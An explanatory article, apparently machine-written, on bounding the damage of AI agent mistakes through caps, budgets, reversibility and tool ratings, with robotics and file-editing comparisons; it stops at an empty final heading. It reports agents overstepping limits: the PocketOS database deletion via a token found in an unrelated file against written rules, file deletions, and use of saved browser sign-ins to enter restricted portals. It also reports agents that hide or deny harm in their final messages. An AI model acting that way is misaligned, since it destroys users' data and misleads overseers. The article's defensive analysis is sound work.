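# Designing the actions open to an AI agent so that its mistakes have bounded consequences

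## How the set of allowed actions limits the damage of a mistake

An AI agent is a program in which an AI model chooses actions and other software carries them out. Some agents edit files, pay invoices or restart servers, and others move a robot's arm. Better training makes their mistakes rarer but does not eliminate them. The people who deploy an agent can also limit the damage from mistakes by restricting the actions open to it. An agent that can pay at most 50 dollars at a time cannot lose 5,000 dollars in a single payment, whatever went wrong in its reasoning. However, it also cannot make a 5,000-dollar payment when someone needs one.

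### Agents, tool calls and harnesses

The word "agent" comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which programs learn from rewards. According to Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026), an agent in that field is a function that takes an observation and returns an action. The environment, or whatever the agent acts on, takes the action and returns a new observation, and the loop repeats. When the agent contains a language model, its actions are typically tool calls, which are structured requests to run a function, such as a payment function with a recipient and an amount filled in.

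The model only writes a request for an action. Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes the steps for Claude models. The developer's application sends the model a user's message and a list of tools, and the model replies with one or more requests. The application runs each operation and sends back the results, and this repeats until the model stops requesting tools. Ordinary code therefore runs between the request and its effect, and most of the limits in use are in that code.

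The harness is the program that carries out an agent's tool calls and can refuse, change or delay them. In some products, the term also covers everything else in the agent except the model. A United Nations University report on the harness as a layer of governance places it between the product a customer buys and the files, browsers and databases in which the agent works. The harness handles approvals, interruptions and recoverable actions.

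The action space is the set of all actions an agent can take, including the values allowed in each action. A payment tool that accepts any amount therefore gives an agent a different action space from one that accepts up to 50 dollars. Designers can make an agent safer by adding actions as well as by removing them. In *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (2025), researchers added one action, quitting the task, and tested 12 models on 144 high-stakes scenarios. Instructions on when to quit made the agents substantially safer. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), a survey of agents that run computer networks, treats the choice of actions as the first step toward safe autonomy, because the main danger is now a wrong change at the wrong time rather than a wrong answer. The survey also describes a test of a GPT-4 agent on 150 Linux administration tasks inside a sandbox,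 an isolated copy of a system, and treats the result as evidence about the agent and the sandbox together.

### Slips and mistakes

The psychology paper *Categorization of Action Slips* (Norman, 1981) defines a slip as an action that the person did not intend. Norman examined roughly 1,000 incidents, including people putting the lid of the sugar bowl on a coffee cup and throwing a dirty shirt into the toilet instead of the laundry basket. Norman took the intention as given and left out errors in setting goals, making decisions and solving problems.

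In *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, a chapter of *The Human Contribution*, James Reason classifies errors by whether the actions went as planned. If they did not, the error is a slip, such as a physician writing 5 milligrams instead of 0.5, or a lapse if memory failed. If the actions went as planned but the plan was inadequate, the error is a mistake, such as a physician picking the wrong formula to adjust an antibiotic for a patient with kidney trouble.

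The distinction helps explain errors but is much less useful for containing them. Both physicians may send the pharmacy a dose that is too large, and a maximum dose enforced there stops both prescriptions without anyone needing to know what either physician was thinking. A harness likewise receives a request without access to the intention behind it, and *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that a valid tool call can be the wrong action. From here on, therefore, "slip" has a wider meaning than Norman or Reason gave it and covers any action that is not what the user wanted, taken without hostile intent. This includes a wrong target, size or unit, whether the fault lay in the plan or in its execution.

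Reason observes that the severity of an error depends far more on circumstances than on psychology. Switching on the kettle instead of the toaster is mildly embarrassing, but a wrongly operated control at Chernobyl was a necessary part of a disaster. Norman's collection includes an experimental text editor in which typing the word "edit" while the program was waiting for commands destroyed the entire manuscript, and then the ability to undo the destruction. This trivial error caused a large loss because the editor accepted those four letters as an instruction to destroy everything. Norman's 1983 paper, *Design rules based on analyses of human error*, concludes that designers should reduce both the occurrence of errors and their effects. Limits on the action space mostly reduce the effects.

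### The kinds of limit

A relative command specifies a change from the present state ("raise the price by 2") rather than the final state, as an absolute command does ("set the price to 40"), so a designer can limit the size of each change directly. A size cap sets the largest value allowed in one action. A rate limit caps the number of actions, or the amount of change, per unit of time, and a budget caps the running total over a period. An action is reversible if someone can restore the earlier state, for example because changes wait in a separate copy until a person commits them. A confirmation requirement makes an action above some threshold of size or risk wait for a person's approval.

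Developers combine these limits. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes nested containers, each restricting the one inside it: a sandbox for the process, then isolated files, restricted network access, rate limits and finally budget caps. The paper's example is Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent for the command line, whose "full-auto" mode is acceptable because the sandbox limits the damage. A limit can therefore give an agent more freedom, since a person no longer has to watch every step. But tighter containment also makes the agent less capable, and the paper describes the designer's central difficulty as finding the tightest sandbox in which the agent can still do its job.

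### How large the loss can get

The arithmetic is short. Let m be the most that one action can cost, r the number of actions the harness permits per hour, T the number of hours from the first wrong action until someone stops the agent, and B the budget. Then

loss ≤ min(B, m · r · T)

If an agent can lose at most 50 dollars per action, may act 20 times an hour and runs for 3 hours before anyone steps in, it can lose at most 50 × 20 × 3 = 3,000 dollars. A budget of 1,000 dollars lowers that maximum to 1,000 dollars.

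A faster reaction lowers the worst-case loss only if it stops the agent before the budget runs out. At full speed this agent can lose its whole budget of 1,000 dollars in the first hour, so cutting the reaction time from three hours to two doesn't change the bound, while cutting it to thirty minutes halves the bound to 500 dollars. The budget works without anyone knowing the reaction time T, which is usually the least certain of the four numbers. However, the harness must check the total before each action, not after it, or the last action can overshoot the budget by up to m. The budget also must not refill while the agent is still going wrong. Because the budget counts good and bad spending alike, it also stops an agent that has made no mistakes at 1,000 dollars.

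### What has to be true for the bound to hold

Multiplying m by the number of actions gives a valid limit on total damage only if a series of actions does no more damage than the sum of what each would do alone. This is often true, but not always. Deleting either a file or its backup does little harm while the other exists, but deleting both loses the data. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* warns that an agent's mistakes can propagate and compound over many turns. The safe way to set m is by the damage an action could do after the worst sequence of permitted actions, which makes deleting a backup as harmful as losing the data.

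Harm can also keep growing after the agent stops. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026) analyzes reported coding-agent incidents, nearly 60% of which did high or critical damage. The financial losses came mainly from agents that set up more computing resources than the job needed. A rented server keeps adding charges until someone switches it off, so the damage m is the hourly price times the number of hours it runs unnoticed. Without a shutdown timer, m has no upper limit.

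The limits must cover every route to the effect. A 50-dollar cap on the payment tool does not limit the agent's spending if the agent can also open a terminal and contact the bank's system directly. Such routes are easy to miss. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* concerns a kind of directory link that makes one folder appear inside another, so a deletion that looks local can remove files elsewhere.

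Counting can also miss actions. Anthropic's servers run some of Claude's tools, including web search and code execution, and one request from a customer's application may trigger several of these operations before a reply comes back. A counter in the customer's harness would record only one request. Retries can also make the count wrong. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* explains that a missing response does not show that an action failed, because the response can get lost after the action succeeds. A harness that counts only confirmed payments may therefore send the same payment twice but count it only once.

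One answer is to enforce the limit at a lower level of the system that several routes to the same effect share. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) proposes that for high-risk operations, such as a recursive delete, the operating system should intercept the low-level calls and either block them or require outside confirmation. Such a block works regardless of the model's goal. But it covers only effects that pass through that operating system, so a payment made at a remote bank needs a limit at the bank.

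Finally, the limit has to be on a quantity that tracks the harm. A dollar limit does this well for payments, but a limit of 20 emails an hour does it badly, since it still allows one email with the whole customer list attached. Timing matters too, because the same command to restart a server does little harm at night and a great deal at the busiest hour. So m is the largest loss over all the situations in which the agent might act, and an estimate based on a typical situation will be too low.

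### Worst case and average

Limiting the worst-case harm is different from reducing the average harm, and evidence that a design does one is weak evidence that it does the other. For example, an agent might make 10,000 payments a year of 20 dollars each and get ten wrong. Nine go to the wrong recipient, for a loss of 180 dollars. In the tenth, the agent confuses cents with dollars and sends 2,000 dollars instead of 20, for a loss of 1,980. A better model that makes mistakes half as often cuts the expected loss from 2,160 dollars to 1,080, but it could still lose 1,980 dollars in one payment. A harness that refuses any payment above 50 dollars doesn't prevent the agent from making any of the ten mistakes, but it blocks the large payment and reduces the year's loss to 180 dollars.

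A cap of 2,500 dollars would not have changed that year's losses, so a study of past averages would show no benefit from it. The cap would still prevent a future payment of 200,000 dollars.

Measures that depend on the model's own choice, like a better model, make harm less frequent but don't cap it, because the model can still go ahead. These include quit instructions and training for restraint. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* recommends such training alongside changes to the harness and the operating system. The lack of a cap matters more as the number of actions grows. If each action independently has a 1-in-1,000 chance of being a slip, the chance of at least one slip in 1,000 actions is about 63%. The survey of network agents scores the two kinds of measure separately, so that a good weighted score cannot make up for failing a hard requirement. That seems right for anyone who has promised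 a maximum loss, though someone who runs thousands of inexpensive, repairable tasks may reasonably care more about the average.

### Robots, trading and software

Engineers in robotics and securities trading faced this problem before language models had tools. In both fields, as in agent software, a program issues commands faster than a person can review them, and a separate layer can check each command before it takes effect. That layer is the motor controller in a robot, the broker's order checks in trading, and the harness in agent software. The formula applies to all three and has the same weak points in each, since a robot can also do harm in a way that nobody limited.

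The fields differ in how easily people can undo an action. In software, a harness can copy a folder before the agent changes it and restore the copy afterwards, and an engineer can reset a test database, but neither can take back a message the agent has sent. A trader who has bought the wrong shares can only sell them at whatever price the market then offers, and a robot that has crushed an object cannot undo the damage.

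Movements and trades have a natural size, which is the difference that matters most for setting limits. A robot's command contains a distance, a speed or a force, and a trading order contains a number of shares and a price. Smaller numbers usually mean less harm, although even a small movement can injure someone whose hand is a centimetre from the gripper. A designer can therefore cap a number that is already in the command.

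Many software commands contain no such number. In April 2026 a coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database of PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental businesses. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* relays the founder's account that a single call removed the database and its volume-level backups, and that a 30-hour outage followed. A rate limit of one call an hour would have let that call through, and the call contained no amount to cap. For commands like this, m depends on what the command can reach: which storage volume it names, what else is on that volume, and what the agent's credentials permit.

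## Finding the worst that each action can do

Even a command that doesn't specify an amount has a worst case, and someone has to find it before choosing a limit. This requires listing every action the agent can take and rating each one by its largest possible loss, how far the harm could spread, whether anyone could repair it, and how long it would take someone to notice. Much of the difficulty is in making the list, because the tools named in an agent's settings may be only a small part of what it can do.

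### Listing what the agent can reach

Some tools, such as one that pays refunds, do one thing, and their arguments show everything they can do. A shell runs any operating system command, so an agent with a shell can do whatever the user's account can do, on that machine and on any other system whose password the account can read. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) compared six coding agents, including Claude Code, Codex and Cursor. All six have a shell as well as built-in tools for reading and editing files, and the harness's rules for the built-in tools do not cover the shell. An agent that may not open a file with the built-in tool can print it with the shell command `cat`. This gap contributed to 77 of the 290 reports of file misuse in the study.

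The entry for a shell therefore has to cover the folders it can write to, the programs on the machine, the network addresses it can contact and every credential in any file it can read. One common credential is an API token, a string of characters that a program sends to an online service to gain access. The list should include every operation each token allows, because an agent may use the token in ways its owner didn't intend.

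A browser signed in to the user's accounts is also a broad credential. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt reported incidents as offline tests, including one in which an OpenAI agent accessed Australian government health portals. Five current models used the browser's saved sign-in to enter the restricted area in 14 of 15 sessions.

### The deletion of PocketOS's database

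The agent that deleted PocketOS's production database had shell access and found a token that the company believed worked only for minor tasks. PocketOS's founder, Crane, posted the first of two first-hand accounts, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, on 25 April 2026, before anyone had recovered the data. The hosting company, Railway, published the second, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, three days later.

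According to Crane, the agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. It ran into a credential that did not match and tried to fix this by deleting a volume, which is a unit of disk storage at Railway. It found the token it needed in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created that token to add and remove web domains, but Railway accepted it for every operation, including deletion. The agent sent a single `volumeDelete` request with the volume's identifier. Railway's interface required no confirmation, and the database was gone in nine seconds.

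The deletion appeared to erase the volume's backups too, and the newest other copy PocketOS could restore was three months old. The next morning, a Saturday, people arrived at rental counters to collect cars, but the rental companies had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the companies reconstruct reservations from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails.

When Crane asked for an explanation, the model generated a reply stating that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. Such replies are weak evidence of why a model acted, though Crane treats this one as a confession. In Wang and colleagues' tests, the final message from Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash omitted or denied the harm in 77 of 136 harmful sessions.

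Railway's account matches Crane's on the request and the token but differs on two points. Crane wrote that every Railway token has full access. Abdelwahab lists narrower kinds, some limited to one project or environment, but concedes that the setup screens did not make the choice obvious. Crane also believed the recent backups were lost, but Abdelwahab explains that the deletion only made them look unavailable and that Railway keeps separate disaster backups at another site.

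Railway restored the data. Tom's Hardware reproduces Crane's announcement of the recovery, dated 27 April, and *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) quotes him as saying that it took 30 minutes once Railway's chief executive stepped in. Some later summaries get this wrong. *Agent-Inflicted Damage* (Halamish and Tokarev, 2026), a report from the security company Cyera, states that PocketOS permanently lost some data.

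The loss was possible because a token for managing domains could also delete storage, and because a deletion requested through the API took effect at once. Railway's dashboard already had safeguards for the same deletion. An earlier post, Abdelwahab's *How We Oops-Proofed Infrastructure Deletion on Railway*, explains that the user must be an administrator and pass a second login check if the account has one, that Railway emails the administrators, and that anyone with access has 48 hours to cancel. The same deletion therefore needed separate ratings for the API and the dashboard.

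Like a size cap or a rate limit, written rules were no use here. Crane reports that Cursor's instructions and the project's instructions both prohibited destructive commands that the user had not requested. A token that worked only for domain operations would have blocked the request. A token limited to one environment might not have, because a token for managing live services' domains would presumably have to work in production, where the database was.

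The 48-hour delay would have saved the data whichever token the agent found. Crane alerted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, so there would have been nearly two days left to cancel the deletion, although customers might still have had a short outage. Railway has since added the delay to its programming interface (*Changelog #0288*, 2026).

### What 290 reports show about the harm

Designers can find failures beyond the PocketOS case in a collection by Zhong and colleagues of 290 public reports, from February 2024 to March 2026, in which coding agents misused files. GitHub, where developers share code and users report faults, supplied 205 of them, and the rest came from social media, product forums, blogs and the US National Vulnerability Database. The researchers left out duplicates and cases in which the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action. Of the reports, 158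 describe confirmed harm, 49 demonstrate a way to attack an agent and 83 describe a weakness without demonstrated harm.

The researchers labelled 100 reports by hand to settle their categories. An AI agent then labelled all 290 reports. The researchers compared its labels with their own for the first 100 and reviewed its output by hand. The shares that follow are of the 207 reports of harm or attack, excluding those that lack the relevant detail.

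Overwriting was the most common kind of harm, at 44%, followed by deletion at 39% and leaks of secrets at 17%. Someone who looks only for delete commands would miss the overwriting, in which agents replaced source code with placeholders or cut files to zero length. It isn't safe to assume that harm will stay inside the project folder, since in 42% of reports it reached system files (15%), the user's other files (14%) or secrets (13%).

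About 40% of the losses were unrecoverable, 23% in full and 17% in part. A further 29% took substantial effort to repair, and 31% were easy to undo. The affected user noticed the harm immediately in 83% of cases, noticed it later in 10%, and remained unaware in 8%. The agent is unreliable at flagging harm, since in 68% of the reports that describe its reaction it carried on as if nothing had gone wrong. The attack demonstrations probably make leaks look more common, and harder to notice, than they would be among slips alone.

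The model was one of the causes in 168 of the 290 reports. In 130 of them it took an action that did not match what the user wanted, in one or more of three ways:

- **Wrong goal (76 reports).** An agent deleted files that the user had asked it to archive.
- **Wrong scope (50 reports).** An agent that was supposed to delete only the files it had created deleted all the project's code.
- **Incorrect use of a tool (27 reports).** An agent tried to delete a file named "~". The shell treats that character as shorthand for the user's home directory, so the command deleted the home directory.

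Because of these errors, an agent may delete something that has little to do with the request. A designer should therefore rate a delete command as if it will delete the most valuable target within reach.

### What public reports cannot show

Nobody knows how many agent sessions ended without an incident, so none of these shares is a failure rate. Claude Code accounts for 97 of the 290 reports and Copilot for 28, but nobody can tell which fails more often without knowing how much people used each product. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN et al., 2026) adds that counts depend on who publishes, and that people seldom report the controls that worked. People are also more likely to complain about a permanent loss than about a file they restored in a minute, so the true share of unrecoverable slips is probably below 40%. These gaps matter less for estimating a worst case, since one well-documented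 report is enough to show that an effect is possible.

Some other collections come from companies with a commercial interest in the subject. Halamish and Tokarev work for Cyera, which sells products called Agent Guardian and AI Runtime Protection. They started from 7,246 public records and kept 344 cases as verified, of which 188 involved direct harm without an attacker. They sorted the records with a language model and reviewed the results by hand. Their largest category, real-world damage, contains 137 incidents: 65 deletions, 30 disruptions of services or physical systems, 23 silent corruptions of data and 19 financial losses. Their three main categories add up to 218, which matches neither 344 nor 188, so the counts are best read as rough.

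Kumar and colleagues work at Anaconda and disclose that it sells agent-security products. Their registry has 487 records from 2022 to 2026. In 92 of them, something failed without an attacker, and 87 of those failures did real harm. The registry helps little with the ratings because the sources too rarely record whether anyone could reverse the action or how much money it cost.

Academic collections are less commercially motivated but rely on similar public material. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) classifies failures between agents and people using 695 incidents from public repositories. Wang and colleagues, at Texas A&M University, collected 253 incidents and checked each against the most detailed source available. They corrected 76 records and found that sources contradicted two more. In one of these, a headline blamed an AI agent for deleting a finished season of a Swedish television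 show, but the broadcaster investigated and blamed human error.

In that collection, 62 of the 72 incidents that did harm in practice had no attacker. Data loss was the most common harm (32), and the most common cause was a wrong target (23), such as the wrong folder, recipient or amount. Incidents without an attacker rose from 13 in 2025 to 77 in the first ten months of 2026, but people also used agents more, so the rise does not show that each agent became less careful. The collections all support giving accidents as much attention as attacks, but they share many sources, so their agreement is weaker evidence than four independent counts would be.

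### Why the text of a command is a poor guide

It is hard to list every dangerous command by its text, because many texts can have the same effect. Zhong and colleagues point out that someone who wants to prevent deletion must block `rm`, `unlink`, `find -delete`, Python's `os.remove` and countless alternatives. Most coding agents still use something like such a list. Codex CLI, for example, ships with 120 rules that match patterns in shell commands.

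The same command can also have different effects, and this problem is harder because a longer list won't solve it. The command `python3 setup.py` runs whatever code is in that file. Terraform, a program for managing cloud servers, has a command `terraform destroy` that removes whatever resources are in its records. Claude Code once ran it and removed the live systems of DataTalks.Club.

Wang and colleagues tested this with a reconstruction of a July 2025 incident, in which a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a customer's production database. They built two copies of a software project with a bug to fix. In both, an agent would naturally type `make test` to check its work, so a filter that reads only the command could not distinguish them. In the first copy, the tests recreated a table in the production database, which erased 1,206 records. In the second, they used a temporary database.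 Current models wiped the production records in about half of their sessions with the first copy and in none of the 15 sessions with the second.

Across all 108 reconstructions, differences between the situations explained 75% of the variation in how often harm occurred, and differences between the five models explained 2%. The environments were simulated, but a gap this large suggests that a rating should describe what the agent is connected to, and that changing the model is no reason to relax the rating.

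Reading the surrounding code does not reliably solve the problem either. Zhong and colleagues wrote 11 small tasks in which a routine command, such as checking code style or deleting old build files, also destroyed something. Some commands were readable scripts and others were compiled programs. Claude Code and Copilot each failed ten tasks. Codex asked permission to run the commands outside its sandbox, but its prompts showed only the command, so a user could not foresee the damage. With YoloFS, the researchers' own filesystem, Claude Code saw a list of changed files after each command and reversed the damage itself in eight tasks. The researchers designed these tasks to expose the weakness, so the scores are poor evidence of everyday failure rates.

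An action's rating should list the files, database records, balances, messages and anything else the action could change under the worst settings the agent might encounter. The designer can look for these by running the command in a disposable copy of the system and comparing the copy before and after. This shows only what changed on that run, so the designer must still check which databases and accounts the real settings point to.

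### Rating six tools

The example here is an invented agent that helps run an online shop with 5,000 customers. The owner works out the most harmful call that each tool would accept. Losses are in dollars, and the owner estimated the figures for the customer list and the database. A backup counts as a means of recovery only if the same action cannot destroy it. The time to notice is how long it would take a person or an independent check to catch the error, whatever the agent reports.

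| Tool | Worst single call | Largest loss | Spread | Recoverability | Time to notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search orders | Loads all customers' details into the agent's working text | None by itself | 5,000 customers | Nothing to repair | Does not apply |
| Change a price | Sets a 40-dollar item with 300 in stock to zero | 12,000 | Buyers of one item | Price yes, shipped goods no | Up to 12 hours |
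| Pay a refund | Sends 500 dollars, the tool's maximum, to the wrong customer | 500 | One customer | Only if the customer returns it | Up to 31 days |
| Send an email | Sends the customer list to a stranger | 50,000 | 5,000 customers | None | Minutes to never |
| Delete product photos | Deletes the whole folder | 240, for a day's lost work | All product pages | From last night's copy on another machine | Up to 1 day |
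| Shell on the web server | Deletes the database and its only backup | 200,000 | The whole business | None, since the backup is on the same server | Minutes |

The search tool does no damage by itself, but the email tool is rated so high because an agent with both tools can send out the whole customer list. The refund tool has a low maximum of $500 per call, but a month may pass before anyone compares the accounts. Two wrong refunds a day at that maximum would cost 2 × 31 × $500 = $31,000 over a 31-day month, more than the worst price change.

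The shell's rating must be at least as high as the rating of any tool whose effects it can reproduce. Suppose the owner moves the nightly backup to a storage service whose password is not on the server. The worst deletion would then cost the shop one day's orders, or 2,400 dollars if it takes 60 orders a day at 40 dollars each, plus the time offline. But the shell can still read the customer database and send it to a stranger, so its rating falls only to 50,000 dollars.

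## Choosing between absolute and relative commands

The shop agent's price tool could take absolute commands, such as "set the price to 40", or relative ones, such as "raise the price by 2". The form determines which limits a harness can check from the command alone and what happens when a command arrives twice or is based on old information. It also affects how often the agent completes its task.

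### What each form limits

Suppose a robot arm's gripper is 30 centimetres from the base and should be at 35. The absolute command is "go to 35", and the relative command, which roboticists call a delta action, is "move out by 5". If the model's number is ten times too large, the absolute command becomes "go to 350", which is beyond the arm's reach, so a simple range check rejects it. The relative command becomes "move out by 50", which may still be within reach and pass the check. But the check would also pass a mistaken absolute command of "go to 5", which would sweep the gripper back 25 centimetres through anything in the way.

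Relative commands limit how far a robot's gripper can move only if their size is capped. With a cap of d, one command moves the gripper at most d, but n commands can move it n·d. An arm that takes 30 commands a second, each capped at 1 centimetre, can travel 60 centimetres in two seconds. Restricting absolute commands to a permitted range of positions keeps the gripper within that range however many commands arrive, but a single command can move it from one end to the other. A harness that knows the gripper's current position can enforce both limits on either kind of command, because it can add a relative displacement to that position to get the target, or subtract the position from an absolute target to get the displacement.

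A relative command also needs a starting point. *On the Role of the Action Space in Robot Manipulation Learning* (Aljalbout, Frank and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes commands that start from the robot's measured position from those that start from the previous target. The difference matters when something blocks the arm. The paper's controllers pull each joint towards its target like a spring, so the force grows with the distance to the target. For example, if the pull is 5 newtons per centimetre and the model keeps commanding 1 centimetre forward against an obstacle, starting each command from the measured position keeps the target at most 1 centimetre ahead, and the arm pushes with 5 newtons. If each command starts from the previous target instead, the target is 30 centimetres ahead after 30 commands, and the arm pushes with 150 newtons unless a separate limit stops it.

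Starting from the measured position also has a drawback, because small shortfalls add up. If the arm covers only 95% of the remaining distance at each step, ten 1-centimetre commands move it 9.5 centimetres, compared with about 9.95 if each starts from the previous target. Roboticists call this accumulated error drift. Drift is usually the less serious fault, since a robot with a camera can correct a few millimetres.

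### How the form affects a robot's success

Feng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained more than 500 models and ran more than 13,000 trials on real robots for *Demystifying Action Space Design for Robotic Manipulation Policies*. The models learned by imitating expert demonstrations, usually 250 for each real task. The real tasks were touching a cube, picking up a cup, placing a cup on a plate, and using two arms to put a cube in a bowl. The study also included ten simulated tasks.

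The researchers compared four types of command, which specified either the arm's joint angles or the gripper's position and orientation, in either absolute or relative form. They trained models on each type using regression, which predicts the movement directly, and flow matching, which turns random noise into a movement. Each overall score, out of 100, is the average of seven results from real robots and one from simulation.

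| Training method | What the command specifies | Absolute | Relative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression | Gripper | 63.4 | 78.4 |
| Regression | Joints | 71.2 | 79.7 |
| Flow matching | Gripper | 71.9 | 82.9 |
| Flow matching | Joints | 79.6 | 88.0 |

Relative commands scored 8.4 to 15 points higher in all four pairs. On average, they also scored higher when the researchers changed the number of demonstrations or the length of training, or started from an existing robot model. But on the two-armed task with 500 demonstrations, absolute commands did better in three of the four comparisons.

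The two forms also ran on different schedules. Each model predicted 60 steps at a time, or two seconds of movement. Relative commands did best when the robot carried out about 30 of them before looking again, and absolute commands did best with more, so the main comparison used 30 steps for relative commands and 60 for absolute ones. This compares two tuned designs fairly, but it does not isolate the effect of the command form. The shorter schedule helps limit damage, because a robot that has started towards someone's hand looks again within one second instead of two.

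### Why errors grow in one kind of relative command

When a model predicts a chunk of several movements at once, a relative command can be relative to two different things. A step-wise increment starts from the preceding target in the chunk, while a chunk-wise increment starts from the robot's position at the beginning of the chunk. If s is that position and z₁, z₂, … are the predicted increments, then

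step-wise: target i = s + z₁ + z₂ + … + zᵢ

chunk-wise: target i = s + zᵢ

If every prediction is 1 millimetre too long, the thirtieth step-wise target is 30 millimetres off, because it contains all 30 errors, while the thirtieth chunk-wise target is 1 millimetre off.

Feng and colleagues prove a general version. Let ε₁, …, εₖ be the errors in k predictions, and suppose their combined size, the square root of ε₁² + … + εₖ², is at most δ. With chunk-wise increments, the target errors equal the prediction errors, so their combined size is also at most δ. With step-wise increments, the error in each target is the sum of the prediction errors up to that point, so the combined size of the target errors depends on how much taking running totals can enlarge a list of numbers.

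It is easier to answer in reverse. Taking differences between neighbouring numbers undoes a running total, so the most a running total can enlarge a list is one divided by the least that differencing can leave of it. For differencing, that smallest factor is a known quantity, 2 sin(π/(4k + 2)). The largest enlargement is therefore

1 / (2 sin(π/(4k + 2))) ≈ (2k + 1)/π

At 30 steps the step-wise factor is 61/π, so the errors can be about 19.4 times the original bound. At 60 steps the factor is about 38.5. The chunk-wise factor is 1 at any length.

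Errors approach the worst case only when they are mostly in the same direction. A constant error of 1 millimetre grows by a factor of 17.8 over 30 steps, but independent random errors of equal spread typically grow only by a factor of the square root of (k + 1)/2, or about 4. The proof also assumes the same δ for both kinds of increment, although a displacement over a second is harder to predict than one over a thirtieth of a second. In tests on real robots, chunk-wise increments still did better on all three single-arm tasks, by more than 10% on average.

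The two kinds of increment need different caps. Capping step-wise increments at 1 centimetre keeps neighbouring targets within 1 centimetre of each other, but the arm can still travel 30 centimetres over a 30-step chunk. Capping chunk-wise increments at 10 centimetres keeps every target within 10 centimetres of the start, but if one target is 10 centimetres to the left and the next is 10 centimetres to the right, the arm has to cross 20 centimetres in a thirtieth of a second. Chunk-wise increments therefore need a second cap, on the distance between neighbouring targets.

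### Success is not the same as safety

Feng and colleagues measured task success but not harm. In the cup-lifting task, a robot earned half the score for touching the cup and the full score for lifting it, with no deduction for hitting the table on the way.

Successful attempts tend to involve gentler movement in some settings. *Prism-GRPO* (2026) examined four simulated arm tasks, comparing attempts in scenes where some succeeded and others failed. In at least 89.5% of these scenes, the successful attempts had less forceful unintended contact. The higher scores of relative commands may therefore mean fewer knocks in ordinary use, though this would be evidence about average harm, not the worst case.

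Robots that navigate buildings by following spoken or written instructions show why reaching the goal and avoiding collisions need separate measurements. A robot can bump into things and still reach its goal, so *Successful but Unsafe* (2026) counts "clean" successes, those without any collision, separately from other successes. *Revealing and Bridging the Physical Executability Gap in Vision-Language Navigation* (2026) points out that when a robot fails, a score for reaching the goal cannot show whether it misunderstood its instructions or kept hitting obstacles.

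Direct comparisons of collisions, force or damage between absolute and relative commands are hard to find. *Variable Impedance Control in End-Effector Space* (2019) includes a wiping task in which the amount of force matters, but it compares types of controller. Aljalbout and colleagues define a reusable measure of how often a robot exceeds its limits on joint acceleration or on jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes. This would detect violent movements but not a slow, steady push against a person's hand, which exceeds neither limit.

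Relative commands do not always improve task success either. In *EigenDEXplore*, Gupta, Lum and colleagues (2026) trained simulated robot hands by reinforcement learning, using rewards rather than demonstrations. They mainly studied how a hand should explore new movements, but they also trained relative versions of two of their designs, with five runs of each. Each relative command was added to the previous target, and the result was clipped to the joints' limits. Relative commands did about as well as absolute ones in the SimToolReal training protocol, where a hand and arm moved tools to target positions, but much worse in DeXtreme, where a hand turned a cube to one orientation after another.

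One possible reason is that each increment was a fraction of a joint's range, so a finger might need several steps to make a movement that one absolute command could request. But the two protocols use different hands, tasks and training conditions, so the cause is uncertain. The result does not contradict the larger study, which used grippers and demonstrations and did not establish whether its findings hold for hands with several fingers. A designer should therefore test both forms on the robot and task in question, and should cap the movement whichever form performs better.

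### Patching a file or rewriting it

The same choice exists in software. "Set the stock to 110" is an absolute command, and "add 10 to the stock" is a relative one. A coding agent that rewrites a whole file gives an absolute command, since it supplies the full final text. An agent that sends a patch specifies only a change, and the harness must find where that change belongs in the current file.

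*Look Before You Leap* (Althoubi, 2026) tested how often the harness gets this wrong, using 640 edits to 224 Python files. The correct result of each edit was fixed in advance. Before applying an edit, Althoubi changed the file in ways that might happen after an agent has read it, such as adding a line near the top or altering the indentation. The edit could then succeed, fail with an error message, or fail silently by changing the wrong place.

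| How the edit identifies the place | Correct after the file changed | Silently wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Quotes the old text exactly | 17.6% | 0% |
| Quotes the old text, ignoring differences in spacing | 57.1% | 0% |
| Quotes the old text, accepting an approximate match | 97.7% | 2.3% |
| Quotes the neighbouring lines (a unified diff) | 37.5–53.6% | 0% |
| Gives line numbers | 0% | 99.1% |

Line numbers are dangerous because the harness cannot tell from the command whether they point to the intended code. "Replace lines 40 to 52" is valid for any file with at least 52 lines, even if the intended code now starts at line 41. Function names were safer, but 12.7% of edits that used them changed the wrong function when an unchanged file contained two functions of the same name. Approximate matching's silent error rate rose to 39% when an edit changed two places at once, so it is less safe than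 the table suggests.

Quoting the old text is safe only if the harness refuses an edit when that text appears more than once in the file. When Althoubi let the harness take the first match, about 2% of edits were wrong without raising an error. *Copy-as-Decode* (2026) found the same fault in edits derived from correct solutions, so the model's skill did not affect the results. Search-and-replace produced the wrong file in 2 of 33 Python edits and 3 of 33 JavaScript edits because the software replaced the first of several matches.

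Althoubi's changes to the files were artificial, so the percentages do not measure how often agents damage files in real work, but they do show which formats can fail without warning. Althoubi also wrote a stricter program that rejects any doubtful match. It made one silent error in 8,320 trials, but it applied only 51% of single edits to changed files, compared with 98% for approximate matching. The agent has to reread the file and retry the rest.

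### What safer edits cost in completed work

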